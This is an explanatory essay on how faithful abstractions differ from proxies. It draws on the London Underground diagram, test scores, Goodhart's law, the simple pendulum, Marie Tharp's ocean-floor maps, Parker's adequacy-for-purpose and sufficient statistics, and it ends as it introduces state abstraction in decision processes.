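# Abstractions and proxies: simplifying for a purpose, and how a faithful simplification differs from a convenient stand-in

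## What abstractions and proxies are

An abstraction is a description that keeps the features of a thing that matter for some purpose and leaves out many others. A proxy is a quantity that people measure, or try to raise, in place of the one they care about, usually because it is easier to measure. The two are easy to confuse because both are simpler than what they stand for, and both may give the right answer in ordinary cases. The difference starts to matter when people act on the simplified version or reward somebody for improving it.

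The diagram of the London Underground is a familiar abstraction. Harry Beck, an Underground draughtsman, drew it in 1931, and the first pocket edition appeared in January 1933. According to the London Transport Museum, he kept the sequence of stations, the general direction of the lines and the points where they cross, but abandoned geographic accuracy. He drew the lines horizontally, vertically or at 45 degrees, enlarged the centre, compressed the suburbs and spaced the stations evenly. According to Transport for London's *Original 1933 Tube map*, he modelled it on the circuit diagrams he drew in his day job. The mathematics magazine Plus classes it as a topological map, which ignores distances and angles and shows only how things connect. A passenger going from Brixton to Cockfosters needs to know which line to board and where to change, and the diagram shows this as well as an exact survey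 would, while being much easier to read.

A school test score is a familiar proxy. Parents and ministers care about education, which includes knowledge, skill and judgement and may show its worth only decades later. A test takes a couple of hours and yields a number. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth groups test scores with step counts (for health), GDP (for welfare) and citation counts (for good research). Each number is related to something we value but doesn't capture all of it. Better-educated pupils tend to get higher scores under the conditions in which schools normally teach and examiners normally test. The score is useful because of that tendency, but the tendency can break down.

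### The terms

The *target* is the thing or quantity that people want to learn about from a description or measure, such as the railway network or how well a school educates its pupils. The *purpose* is what someone uses the description for, and it must consist of questions to answer or choices to guide. "Which trains will get me to Cockfosters?" is specific enough to be a purpose, but "understanding the Underground" is too vague.

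An abstraction always has both a target and a purpose. In *What is Abstraction?*, John Wentworth, who works on the theory of abstraction, describes starting with a detailed model and a set of questions about it, then keeping all the information that bears on those questions and discarding the rest. For a gas near equilibrium, the temperature, volume and number of particles are enough to predict the pressure, so we don't need to track individual molecules. The purpose has to come first because, as Wentworth points out, if we choose the questions afterwards to match whatever the description happens to answer, anything is an abstraction of anything. For example, a blank sheet of paper would count as a perfect map of the Underground if we chose no questions for it to answer.

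It is debatable how far this makes abstraction a matter of taste. One of Wentworth's readers proposed a deliberately useless category, DNA sequences whose checksum (a number computed from the string of letters) is prime. It is worthless to almost everyone, but it could decide a case for a detective who knows only that the culprit's DNA has this property. Wentworth grants the point but thinks it matters less than it seems, because some summaries serve a far wider range of goals than others. Writing DNA as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, for example, helps nearly anyone who works with it. That seems right, but a summary that serves many purposes can still fail the one at hand.

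Another reader wanted to reserve the word "abstraction" for ideas that work across very different domains, as addition works for sheep and for numbers. Mathematicians and programmers often use it that way. The two senses are closely related, because we can add sheep only by ignoring nearly everything about them.

The remaining terms concern what people do with a description. An *intervention* is an action that sets a feature of the world to a value, rather than observing the value it has. Reading a garden thermometer is an observation, but holding a candle under it is an intervention on the reading, which then no longer indicates the weather. *Optimisation* is any process that selects or changes states of the world to raise a chosen quantity. A head teacher who tries ten timetables and keeps the one with the best exam results is optimising, and so is a ministry that closes the schools at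 the bottom of a league table. More optimisation means a wider or longer search.

An abstraction summarizes the target itself, and it is right when it keeps what the purpose depends on. A proxy is a stand-in whose match with the target depends on conditions that may stop holding.

Suppose engineers close a tunnel between two stations. The printed diagram is now out of date, but the rule for drawing it is as good as ever: apply the rule to the altered network and the new diagram will answer the same questions. Now suppose a school gives up the spring term to practising past papers. The new scores are not out of date, and the examiners have marked them by the same rule as last year's. Yet they may no longer tell parents what last year's scores told them, because the rule never connected the score to education except by way of how schools usually teach. (How much of this goes on in real schools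 is a question for evidence.)

An abstraction is *faithful* if it gives the same answers as the full description to the questions that matter for its purpose. This must hold in every case where people will use it, including the cases they bring about by acting on it. That last condition is demanding because a description can pass every check that observers make and still fail when somebody relies on it to change things.

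No single literature draws the contrast in exactly these words, and some authors call any simplified measure a proxy. Neth also uses the term fairly loosely, calling his own mathematical model "itself only a proxy" for the phenomenon he is studying. On the distinction above, the model is an abstraction, whether or not it is faithful, because he offers it as a description of the phenomenon and nobody is trying to maximise it.

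The same object can also be an abstraction for one purpose and a proxy for another, as with the Underground diagram. Zhan Guo (2010), in *Mind the Map!*, analysed 18,894 journeys from passenger surveys made between 1998 and 2005, all between pairs of stations with more than one plausible path. He modelled passengers' choice of path statistically, using each path's length on the printed diagram and its real travel time. Passengers were about 0.42 per cent less likely to take a path that looked 10 per cent longer on the diagram, and about 0.19 per cent less likely to take one that really took 10 per cent longer. The ratio between the two effects fell from a little over 2 to about 1.7 for people who travelled at least five days a week, so even regular passengers seemed to give more weight to length on the diagram than to travel time.

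Both effects are small, and the surveys recorded where people went but not whether they had looked at the diagram. Guo's measure of length also reflects the turns and general layout of a path. Still, the result is what one would expect if passengers were judging distances from a diagram that isn't drawn to scale. Between Paddington and Notting Hill Gate, the diagram shows the track running east to west, but it actually runs north to south. The length of a printed line is irrelevant to where a passenger should change trains, but a passenger who uses it to decide which route is quicker is treating it as a proxy for travel time, and it is reliable only where Beck's even spacing happens to match the real distances.

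One remedy is to draw another map for the other purpose. Transport for London's *New Tube map launched to help get Londoners walking* announced one that shows the number of steps between central stations, to accompany an earlier map of walking times. Leicester Square to Covent Garden is 400 steps, or four minutes on foot. The agency's planners said many people do not realise how close some stations are.

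### Three kinds of proxy

Neth separates three ways a proxy can differ from the true value it stands for. A *subset proxy* counts only some of the features that matter. Step count, for example, is a subset proxy for health. It measures walking, which helps keep people well, but leaves out sleep, diet and much else. Neth calls these missing features *unmentioned features*.

A proxy can also have all the right features but combine them by too simple a formula. Neth describes a value that is properly a weighted sum of two features, but nobody knows the weights, so people just add the features together. This can reverse a ranking. If a school cares three times as much about reading as about arithmetic, and Ann scores 60 in reading and 80 in arithmetic while Ben scores 75 and 60, then Ben should rank first, with 285 points to Ann's 260. Adding the raw marks puts Ann first, 140 to 135, even though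 the sum includes both subjects.

A *correlated proxy* is a feature we track because we believe it goes together with the one we value. It need not contain any part of what we value. Citation counts are close to a pure case. Citations don't make a paper better, but good papers tend to attract them, so the count gives some information about quality.

Real measures are often mixtures of these kinds. A test has something of all three because it covers some of what a school teaches, adds up the marks with weights that may have been chosen more for convenience than through careful thought, and records performance on one morning, which is evidence of knowledge rather than the knowledge itself.

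Abstractions and proxies overlap, because a subset proxy is also an abstraction. It summarises the target using some of the target's own features, as the Underground diagram does, and its only fault is that it leaves out something important. It is therefore useful to ask what a subset proxy leaves out and whether the purpose depends on that, while for a correlated proxy one has to ask what keeps the two features together and whether it will continue to do so.

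The answers can change even when the measure doesn't. Neth imagines a university department that measures its research by its number of publications. At first, trying to raise the number improves the research. But time is limited, and the count doesn't reflect how significant or original a paper is, so the staff put less effort into both and send journals variations on the same paper. The number keeps rising while the research gets worse. The count left out significance from the start, but this did little harm until people had a reason to sacrifice significance for more publications. Neth calls cases like this *proxy failure*, in which raising the proxy eventually lowers the value it stood for, and there are proofs about when it must happen.

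### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In July 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England, contributed "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" to a conference in Sydney hosted by the Reserve Bank of Australia. The Reserve Bank identifies it as the first paper to refer to what became Goodhart's law. In Goodhart's (2006) restatement, any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

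The regularities Goodhart had in mind were relationships between monetary quantities and the rest of the economy that had seemed dependable enough to guide central banks. In his later account, reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he says some weakening was to be expected after the upheavals of 1973 and 1974, which included an oil shock, a sharp rise in inflation and a property boom and bust. But he was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the quantities the authorities had chosen as targets. He adds that he meant the law as a humorous throwaway line.

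This evidence is only suggestive, because the authorities did not pick their targets at random. If they favoured the quantities with the best past records, some disappointment was to be expected anyway, since the best of several noisy records is usually ahead partly by luck.

Most people know the law in a different form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that sentence in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the audit of British universities, though writers including Neth often credit it to Goodhart's 1975 paper. *'Improving ratings'* cites Keith Hoskin's chapter *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), which paraphrased the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

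Goodhart's version describes what tends to happen when people try to use a relationship they have observed to control an outcome. Strathern's version is unqualified, and taken literally it is false. A sprinter who trains to lower her time over 100 metres does not make that time a worse measure, because the time is what she wants to improve. The law applies to proxies, where the measure can improve without the thing valued improving.

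Using a proxy is still often reasonable, because the true value may be hard or impossible to measure and people have to decide somehow. Neth's simplest model shows how maximizing a proxy can reduce true value. The model has two goods, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, and the true value of a state is their sum. Resources are finite, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, and neither good can fall below zero. The best attainable state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who can measure only happiness and maximizes it ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty.

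Whether that is a disaster depends on the starting point. If beauty and happiness both start at 3, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If both start at 2, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so even this crude proxy is better than doing nothing. A gentler use of the proxy would have been better still, since leaving beauty at 2 and raising happiness to 4 gives a total of 6.

Neth also compares the loss from using a proxy with the loss from doing without one. In the model, the gap between the best attainable state and the one that the happiness measure leads to is about 2.4. If discovering and pursuing the true value would sacrifice more than that, the proxy is the better choice. Outside a toy example, nobody can calculate this gap without already knowing how much beauty counts.

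## Leaving out, misstating, and being good enough for a purpose

The Underground diagram leaves out the streets above the tunnels and shows winding tracks as straight lines. Philosophers of science usually distinguish abstraction, which leaves something out, from idealisation, which deliberately gets something wrong. Sánchez-Dorado (2025), in *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking*, finds this view in the work of Nancy Cartwright, Martin Jones, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Arnon Levy, among others. Jones describes abstraction as "complete silence" about the features a model omits. Economists idealise when they assume that everyone is perfectly rational, as do ecologists when they simulate an infinite population.

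An idealisation is an assumption that the modeller knows is false but has a reason for making. A physicist who treats a rough table as frictionless is idealising, but one who believes that it has no friction is mistaken. Whether a description is abstract does not depend on what anyone believes, and it is a matter of degree. "A parcel" is more abstract than "a parcel weighing two kilograms", and both may be true of the same parcel.

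If we could cleanly separate omissions from misstatements, we could quickly judge simplifications. Omissions would make a description less informative but not wrong, so we would need to worry only about the misstatements. Sánchez-Dorado suspects that some philosophers keep the distinction partly because it makes abstraction look harmless in this way.

### The simple pendulum

A pendulum shows both kinds of simplification. Textbooks give the time it takes to swing across and back as T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length of the string and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A pendulum one metre long takes about two seconds.

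The formula comes from Newton's second law. When the string makes an angle θ with the vertical, gravity pulls the bob back along its arc with a force of mg sin θ, where m is the bob's mass. This force equals the mass times the acceleration along the arc, so the mass cancels and leaves θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ, where θ″ is the angular acceleration. No simple formula solves that equation exactly. Physicists therefore replace sin θ with θ, in radians, because the two are nearly equal when the angle is small. The equation becomes θ″ = −(g/L)θ, and its solutions repeat every 2π√(L/g) seconds.

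The derivation never mentions the bob's colour and holds whatever that colour is, so leaving it out is pure omission. Replacing sin θ with θ is a misstatement, because the two are equal only when the pendulum hangs straight down. As a result, if the bob starts at an angle θ₀, the true period is longer than the formula's by a fraction of roughly θ₀²/16, with further terms that matter at large angles. The excess is about 0.05 per cent for a start at 5 degrees, 7 per cent at 60 degrees and 18 per cent at 90 degrees.

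Even the smallest of these errors can matter. For a pupil timing ten swings of a one-metre pendulum with a stopwatch, the error at 5 degrees is about a hundredth of a second, less than the delay in pressing the button. But if a clockmaker cut a pendulum to the length given by the formula and let it swing 5 degrees to each side, the clock would lose about 41 seconds a day.

Mass is less straightforward to leave out than colour, since it cancels only because the derivation also leaves out the air. Air buoys up the bob and so weakens the pull towards the bottom of the swing, and this effect is larger for less dense bobs. Buoyancy alone lengthens the period of a solid steel ball by less than 0.01 per cent, but that of a table-tennis ball by about 0.7 per cent. For a table-tennis ball swinging through 5 degrees, leaving out the air causes more than ten times as much error as the misstatement.

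Leaving out the air may not even count as an omission, because an equation with no term for air resistance implies that the pendulum will swing for ever, which is false. The equation also has no term for the bob's colour, but that implies nothing false about the colour.

### Why the line is hard to draw

The trouble with the air is an example of a more general problem. In a 2021 book that Sánchez-Dorado quotes, Collin Rice argues that leaving out some features almost always distorts others. His example, from the philosopher Helen Longino, is that leaving out the environment distorts the contribution of genes to an organism's development.

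A description meant only to leave something out can mislead readers about what it keeps. Suppose one variety of wheat grows to 90 centimetres on wet ground and 60 on dry, while another grows to 75 on both. A table that leaves out the ground can give only one height for each variety. If half the fields are wet, the average is 75 centimetres for both, and a farmer who reads the table will conclude that the choice of variety makes no difference to height. In fact, the first variety grows 15 centimetres taller than the second on wet ground and 15 centimetres shorter on dry.

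Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, also argues against the idea that a model's accurate parts account for its success while its inaccurate parts are harmless. He argues that this idea needs three assumptions. The first is that we can separate the features of the world that matter to the outcome from those that don't. The second is that we can separate what a model's accurate parts contribute from what its inaccurate parts contribute. The third is that in a successful model, the accurate parts correspond to what matters and the inaccurate parts distort only what doesn't matter. Rice sets aside the first assumption and argues that many of the best scientific models violate the other two.

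One of Rice's examples is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature to the amount of gas. The theory behind it assumes that molecules take up no room, exert no forces on one another at a distance and have statistically independent velocities. Independence lets physicists describe the velocities statistically using the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. Rice argues that the mathematics no longer applies without these assumptions, so removing the false parts of the model would not leave an accurate part behind.

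That seems too strong for gases. Physicists have long used van der Waals's equation, which corrects the ideal gas law for the volume of the molecules and the attraction between them. It is still idealised, but it shows that people can sometimes repair a model's false assumptions a few at a time. The θ₀²/16 correction does the same for the pendulum.

Rice's better example is the Hardy–Weinberg model from genetics. Suppose a gene has two versions, A and B, and 70 per cent of the copies in a population are A. With random mating, the model predicts that 49 per cent of individuals will have two copies of A (0.7²), 42 per cent will have one of each (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) and 9 per cent will have two copies of B (0.3²). It also predicts that these shares will stay the same in every later generation. The model gets this result by assuming an infinite population with no mutation, migration or natural selection.

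Every real population is finite, so chance alone shifts the shares from one generation to the next, which geneticists call drift. In an idealised breeding population of 50, the share of A typically shifts by 4 to 5 percentage points in a generation, and in one of 5,000 by less than half a point. Drift affects every real population, so the model distorts something that matters. Yet geneticists often use Hardy–Weinberg as a baseline, treating a departure from its proportions as a sign that one of its assumptions has failed. For that purpose the model has to leave out selection and migration, because geneticists could not detect them by comparing a population with a model that already allowed for them.

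Rice still thinks such models can be useful, because very different systems can show the same large-scale behaviour, as some magnets and fluids do near their critical points. Physicists call this universality. If an ideal gas and a real one behave alike in this sense, the ideal gas can show how pressure depends on temperature even though its molecules are nothing like real ones. The dependence then holds for different reasons in the model and in the world. Anyone relying on such a model needs to know why it agrees with the real system and how far the agreement extends, and the same is true of a correlated proxy.

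One could preserve the standard distinction by defining an omission as an abstraction if it is harmless and an idealisation if it distorts something important. Leif Hancox-Li, as reported by Sánchez-Dorado, thinks there is no general way to tell the two apart without some decision of this sort. But whether an omission is harmless depends on the purpose, so the same omission in the same equation would be an abstraction for one question and an idealisation for another. Leaving out the air, for example, barely changes the predicted period of a steel pendulum but greatly changes how long it is predicted to keep swinging.

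### Marie Tharp's maps of the ocean floor

Modellers often decide what to leave out before they know what matters. Sánchez-Dorado uses the work of Marie Tharp, an American geologist and oceanographer, to show how they may find out as they work.

In the 1950s Tharp and her colleague Bruce Heezen mapped the floor of the Atlantic from ships' echo soundings. They plotted the ships' tracks on a chart and drew the depths along each track as a profile, exaggerating heights forty times relative to horizontal distances. They sketched the peaks and valleys of each profile onto the chart. They had no soundings between the tracks, so they filled the gaps by extending trends from the profiles on either side. They called these additions "educated guesses".

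The most obvious omission from the finished maps is the water. Tharp drew the ocean floor as if the basin were empty and the sun were casting shadows across it. She had to invent the shadows, and this misstatement was possible only because she had left out the water.

The exaggerated heights were also a large misstatement. At forty to one, a slope of 1 degree looks like about 35 degrees, which would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know how steep the mountains were. But with true proportions, the profile of the Mid-Atlantic Ridge would have been almost a flat line. The exaggeration let Tharp see a V-shaped valley running along its crest. The valley was evidence for continental drift, which was not widely accepted at the time, and even Heezen once dismissed her findings as "girl talk". Her maps later became central to the work that led geologists to accept plate tectonics.

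Sánchez-Dorado concludes that abstraction involves ordering and connecting as well as omitting. Tharp could not have begun by discarding everything irrelevant to the rift valley, because she did not yet know it was there. Stuart and Kozlov (2024), in *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing*, make a similar point by contrasting "subtractive" abstraction with a "generative" kind, which they find in both abstract art and science.

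The educated guesses support this view because they fit neither half of the standard distinction. When Tharp drew a mountain between two tracks, she added to the data and hoped the mountain was really there. She put a large white legend over an area with almost no soundings. She also suggested drawing mermaids and shipwrecks next to it to hint that much of the map was guesswork, but Heezen refused.

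Sánchez-Dorado goes further and, following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, calls abstraction a way of making worlds. She grants that the ridge was there all along but agrees with the philosopher Catherine Elgin that this is trivial, because we have little reason to care about relationships that nobody has represented. Yet whether a feature is really there matters to someone deciding whether to rely on the map. If there is no mountain where Tharp guessed one, the map is wrong there, however coherent the whole picture is. Sánchez-Dorado convincingly explains how people arrive at an abstraction, but a finished map still has to match the sea floor in whatever respects its users need.

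Demetris Portides, another philosopher of science, treats abstraction and idealisation as two uses of selective attention. This fits the pendulum well, since someone thinking about length and gravity ignores both the bob's colour and the small difference between sin θ and θ. His view helps explain why abstraction and idealisation so often occur together, but it doesn't show which kinds of neglect will cause trouble.

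The distinction between omission and misstatement survives only as a difference between claims, and most models contain both sorts. A description omits a feature of the target if using it commits us to nothing about that feature, and misstates the feature if using it commits us to something false. Using the pendulum formula commits us to nothing about the pendulum's colour, but using it for a swing of 60 degrees commits us to a period about 7 per cent too short. Classifying a simplification as an omission or a misstatement doesn't tell us whether the answer will be good enough. For that, we need to find out whether the answer depends on any omitted feature, and how much error any misstatement introduces and over what range.

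### Adequacy for purpose

In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) proposes that scientists should test whether a model is good enough, or adequate, for a particular purpose. She sees two problems with saying that a model's agreement with observations confirms the model, as scientists sometimes do. If the model contains idealisations, they usually know from the start that it is false, so it makes little sense to look for evidence that it is true. Talk of confirmation can also lead people to trust the model's other results without good reason.

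She defines adequacy in two ways. A model is adequate *in an instance of use* if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether human greenhouse gas emissions caused most of the warming since 1950, and correctly concludes that they did. The model was adequate on that occasion, even if the same method would often give wrong answers about other changes in the climate. A model is adequate *for a type of use* if using it in that way is very likely to achieve the purpose.

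Parker's main example of reliability in a type of use is a computer model of storm surges, the local rises in sea level that come with hurricanes. The purpose is to predict whether the surge at particular places on the American coast will exceed certain hazardous levels in the next 48 hours. The users are forecasters at the National Hurricane Center, who follow a set method in their usual circumstances. Parker specifies that these include a working power supply and a climate like today's. The model is adequate if, under these conditions, the forecasters are very likely to be right about the thresholds. It need not predict the height of the water exactly. (She simplifies here, since real forecasts may give probabilities.)

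The condition about the climate is easy to overlook. If the climate changed enough, the forecasters could follow the same steps with the same software, but they could no longer use the model's good record to judge how far to trust it.

How likely success has to be depends on the stakes. Lusk and Elliott (2022) argue in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment* that scientific assessment should consider goals that philosophers have traditionally kept separate from the pursuit of knowledge. A coastal town, for instance, may prefer several needless evacuations to one flood without warning. A model that errs towards false alarms could then suit the town better than one that makes fewer errors overall.

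Parker argues that an adequate model must fit its target, user, method, circumstances and goal together. She gives examples of models that fail for reasons other than a poor match with the target. A delicate physical model may be useless in a room that vibrates. Very accurate equations may be too complicated for the people who need an explanation to find one in them. An idealisation may amplify the errors that forecasters commonly make when estimating starting conditions, so the model fails with their present method but would succeed with a better one.

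Her real case is a 2014 study by Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, which assessed a model for ranking water policies in the Rhine delta up to the end of the century. The model had to be reasonably accurate about floods and droughts. It also had to run fast enough for the team to explore many policies within a five-year programme, and the team valued being able to explain it to the people affected and adapt it with them. A slower and more detailed model might have been worse for this purpose even if it resembled the delta more closely.

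Parker's account also allows a model to be adequate because its errors cancel. A predictive model may, for example, get two contributing quantities badly wrong in opposite directions. Correcting only one of these errors would make the predictions worse. This is why evaluators often can't check a model's adequacy one feature at a time, even though they can check its accuracy that way. Parker thinks this agrees with what Rice says about explanation, though she finds it unclear whether he also means to deny that we can check accuracy piece by piece.

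Adequacy in this sense differs from faithfulness, which requires an abstraction to give the right answer in every case where people will use it. A storm-surge model that missed one dangerous surge in fifty would not be faithful, but it might be adequate. A street map might preserve every fact about the Underground and still be inadequate for passengers who can't find their station on it.

Parker means her definitions to cover tools in general, so proxies can be adequate too. If citation counts reliably pick out good papers under present citation habits, they are adequate for that type of use. So knowing that something has been adequate so far doesn't tell us whether it is an abstraction or a proxy. We also need to know why it works, and whether using it will change the conditions that make it work.

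### Objections to Parker's account

Parker considers the worry that her view is too demanding. If evaluators have to consider the target, user, method, circumstances and goal all at once, they may rarely find out whether a model is adequate. Joel Katzav argued in 2014 that this was true of climate models and long-term predictions. He proposed asking whether the models' results are "real possibilities", roughly outcomes that we have no good reason to rule out.

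Parker replies that Katzav has only changed the purpose. For example, scientists may be unable to show that a model is adequate for predicting warming to within half a degree, but still be able to show that it is adequate for revealing what might happen. This answers the objection to her definition, but it is little help to an engineer who needs to know how high to build a sea wall. Parker accepts that evaluators will sometimes remain uncertain whether a model is adequate for anything they currently care about. She thinks this uncertainty reflects the state of our knowledge, and that no account of evaluation can remove it.

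Climate scientists sometimes judge models separately for each purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a conference paper, describes how they evaluated CMIP6, a large international group of climate models. They gave some models less weight, or excluded them, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. A single overall score for each model would have hidden this difference.

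A second worry is that Parker's view makes accurate representation seem no more important than convenience. As computers get faster, practical limits may fade, and the most detailed and accurate models might eventually be best for almost everything. Parker agrees that high-fidelity models are often desirable, but she expects some reasons for preferring simpler ones to persist, because people's ability to understand a model will not grow with computing power.

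An experiment that Guo describes in his review of research on transit maps supports her view. In 1983 Hall studied students travelling on foot or by bus from a university campus to a library 1.5 miles away. Students with transit maps arrived significantly sooner than students without them, but students with both maps and timetables were slower than students with only maps. Although the timetables were relevant, the extra information seems to have made the students worse at the task.

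A detailed and accurate model is more likely to serve a purpose its makers never thought of, and Parker's reply does not refute this advantage. It matters a great deal for scientific data, because researchers often share their data with strangers.

Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good tool for evaluating data models when some people generate the data and others use them. (A data model is, roughly, what scientists have after cleaning and organising their raw measurements.) She is challenging Parker and the philosopher Alisa Bokulich, who argued in 2021 that scientists should judge data models, like theoretical models, by their adequacy for particular purposes. Her example comes from the use of computers to study microbiomes, the communities of microbes that live in places such as the human gut.

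Suppose a laboratory sequences DNA from gut samples and, to reduce the effect of sequencing errors, groups bacteria whose sequences are nearly identical. The grouped data may be excellent for a researcher who wants to know which broad families of bacteria are common. But a researcher who later downloads the same file to follow a single strain through a hospital may find that the grouping has merged it with harmless relatives. The laboratory could not have asked whether its data were adequate for tracking that strain, because nobody had yet proposed to track it.

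Parker could correctly answer that, by her definition, the file is adequate for one researcher and inadequate for the other. Wallis questions how useful that definition is when people have to decide how to process the data, since they may have no particular purpose in mind or may know only their own. The same problem can arise with any abstraction used by people who didn't make it. Its makers chose what to leave out with certain questions in mind, and a later user may not know what those questions were.

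### Using the Underground diagram for the wrong purpose

The Underground diagram is an abstraction of this kind. Millions of people use it, not always for the purpose Beck had in mind. Guo reports a test in which the diagram captured only about 4 per cent of the variation in the network's real spatial relationships. It is a very poor picture of where things are, but that hardly matters for finding out which line to take and where to change.

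The diagram's distortion of distance matters when passengers judge journey times by eye, and those Guo studied seemed to give more weight to length on the diagram than to real travel time. The Piccadilly and Victoria lines meet at both Green Park and King's Cross. The version he studied showed Green Park as a single overlapping dot and King's Cross as two separate stations joined by a long link. Guo thinks this may also mislead passengers into avoiding King's Cross and changing too often at Green Park. Beck's rule of preserving connections doesn't cover the length of the walk between platforms, but a passenger who sees a long link can easily take it for a long walk.

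Passenger surveys cannot fully separate a map's influence from other things that affect people's choices, such as crowding or habit. In *Do you believe in transit schematic maps?*, Grison and Leprévost instead asked more than 2,000 people who lived outside the Paris region to plan routes on several modified versions of its transit map. The railway was the same in every version, and changing how the map showed interchange stations influenced the routes people chose. But people who don't know a network have little except the map to go on, so they may rely on it more than regular passengers would. Although the Paris study gives better evidence that map design can change choices, Guo's gives better evidence about people who already know the trains.

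In Parker's terms, a passenger who uses a diagram to compare journey times has changed the goal, and with it the features the diagram must show accurately. Users and circumstances can matter as much. New York introduced a schematic subway map in 1972 and replaced it with a more geographic one in 1979. According to Guo, passengers found the distortion unacceptable. The 1972 map showed Central Park, which is long and narrow from north to south, as a wide rectangle running east to west. It also put the station at 50th Street and Broadway on the wrong side of Eighth Avenue. Many New York stations are named after numbered streets, so a passenger coming up the stairs could easily notice the error.

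Guo suggests that transport agencies could use map design to help solve planning and operational problems. For example, an agency might draw a crowded interchange to look less convenient than it is, so that some passengers change elsewhere. The map would then be adequate for the agency's purpose partly because it misled passengers who were using it to find a convenient route.

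## What a summary must keep to answer questions and guide choices

Someone who reads only a summary would like to know whether the missing details could have changed the answer. Statisticians have an exact test for this. Write L for the full state of the target, with every detail included, and f(L) for a summary calculated from it. The summary is *sufficient* for a question Q if, for every state that can occur,

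P(Q | L) = P(Q | f(L)).

The left-hand side is the probability of each possible answer to Q for someone who knows the full state, and the right-hand side is the probability for someone who knows only the summary. If the two are always equal, the summary is as useful as the full state for answering Q.

The full state is a sufficient summary of itself, but we usually want a smaller one, and there is a limit to how small it can get. If a sufficient summary groups two states together, f(L) is the same for both, so the right-hand side is the same and the left-hand side must be too. Two states give the same answer when they give the same probabilities, so a sufficient summary never groups together states that give different answers. It may separate states that give the same answer, but it doesn't need to. The smallest sufficient summary therefore groups together exactly the states that give the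 same answer.

### Two records of ten coin flips

Suppose we record coin flips as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and compare 1111100000 with 1010101010. Both records contain five ones. How likely is the next flip to be heads?

The answer depends on how the flips arise. Suppose they are independent, the coin has a fixed chance p of landing on one, and before seeing any flips we think every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Any record of ten flips with k ones then has probability pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, whatever their order, so the order doesn't affect what we should believe about p or the next flip. Averaging over the possible values of p gives a probability of (k + 1)/12 that the next flip is a one, which is 1/2 for both records. The count of ones is therefore a sufficient summary. It sorts the 1,024 possible records into 11 groups, and no smaller summary is sufficient, because each count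 gives a different probability for the next flip.

Now suppose that each flip depends on the one before. The chance of a one after a one and the chance of a one after a zero are both unknown, and we start by treating every value of each as equally likely. Both records end in a zero, so the prediction depends on what followed the earlier zeros. In 1111100000, a zero followed each of the four earlier zeros, so the probability that the next flip is a one is (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 1/6. In 1010101010, a one followed each of them, so the probability is (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 5/6. Both records contain five ones, so the count alone is not enough to predict the next flip.

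Someone who kept only the count could not discover the mistake, but the full records provide some evidence of it. If we treat the first flip as equally likely to be a one or a zero, 1111100000 is about 9 times as probable under the dependent model as under the independent one, and 1010101010 is about 46 times as probable. We therefore need the order of the flips to find out whether we can safely discard it.

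A summary can also be sufficient for one question but not for a slightly broader one. Under the dependent model, the probability that the next flip is a one is 5/6 after either 0000011111 or 1010101010. If we care only about the next flip, the smallest sufficient summary puts these records in the same group. But the probability that the next two flips are both ones is 5/7 after 0000011111 and only 5/42 after 1010101010, because a one is never followed by another one in the second record. A summary that answers both questions has to distinguish the two records.

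### The cost of a summary when people make choices

People often use summaries to choose what to do, and a choice may need less information than a prediction does. Of the two wheat varieties described earlier, one grows to 90 centimetres on wet ground and 60 on dry, while the other grows to 75 on both. Suppose a merchant who knows this has to pick a variety for each field on a list, half the fields are wet, and the buyers want long straw. If the list records which fields are wet, the merchant can send the first variety there and the second to the dry fields, for an average of 82.5 centimetres. If the list leaves out the ground, the best possible average is 75, which is 7.5 centimetres shorter.

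The *decision loss* from a summary is this fall in the best achievable expected value:

loss = E[maxₐ E(U | L, a)] − E[maxₐ E(U | f(L), a)].

Here U is the value of the outcome, a is the action, and E is the average over what might happen. Each half of the formula describes someone who always takes the best action given what they know, which is the full state in the first half and only the summary in the second.

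The loss is zero if a summary is sufficient for everything that affects U, but it can also be zero when the summary is far from sufficient. Suppose the second variety grew to only 50 centimetres. The first would then be taller on both kinds of ground, and the merchant would choose it for every field with or without the missing information. The list would still be useless for predicting whether the crop in a particular field will grow to 60 centimetres or 90.

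Decision loss also limits how much the missing detail is worth. In the original example, the merchant should not pay more for a survey of the ground than 7.5 extra centimetres of straw would earn. Decision theorists call this idea the value of information. The management consultant Henry Weil (1983) used it in *What is an Adequate Model?* to argue, as Parker later did, for judging models by the job they have to do. He reasoned that some decisions are more sensitive than others to the quality of the information used.

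For Weil, an adequate model must also be one that managers trust enough to act on. Decision loss leaves this out because its formula assumes that people make the best possible use of whatever information they have. More detail can then never hurt, since anyone can ignore it. But Hall's students took longer to reach the library when they had timetables as well as maps, which shows that real people may not manage to ignore the extra detail. So zero decision loss means only that a summary permits the best choice, and a badly presented summary could meet that standard while leading nearly everyone to a worse choice.

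### Summaries for planning several steps ahead

The merchant makes only one choice per field. It is harder to say what a summary must keep when each choice affects which choices come next. Researchers often describe such problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs). At each step, the decision-maker is in some state and takes an action, which brings a reward and leads to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each state, and planning means looking for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

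Full descriptions of the state can be enormous, so planners group states together. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, ordered five types of grouping by what states must have in common to share a group. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* reviews the same five types. Each condition in the table implies the one below it, so the groups can get larger further down.

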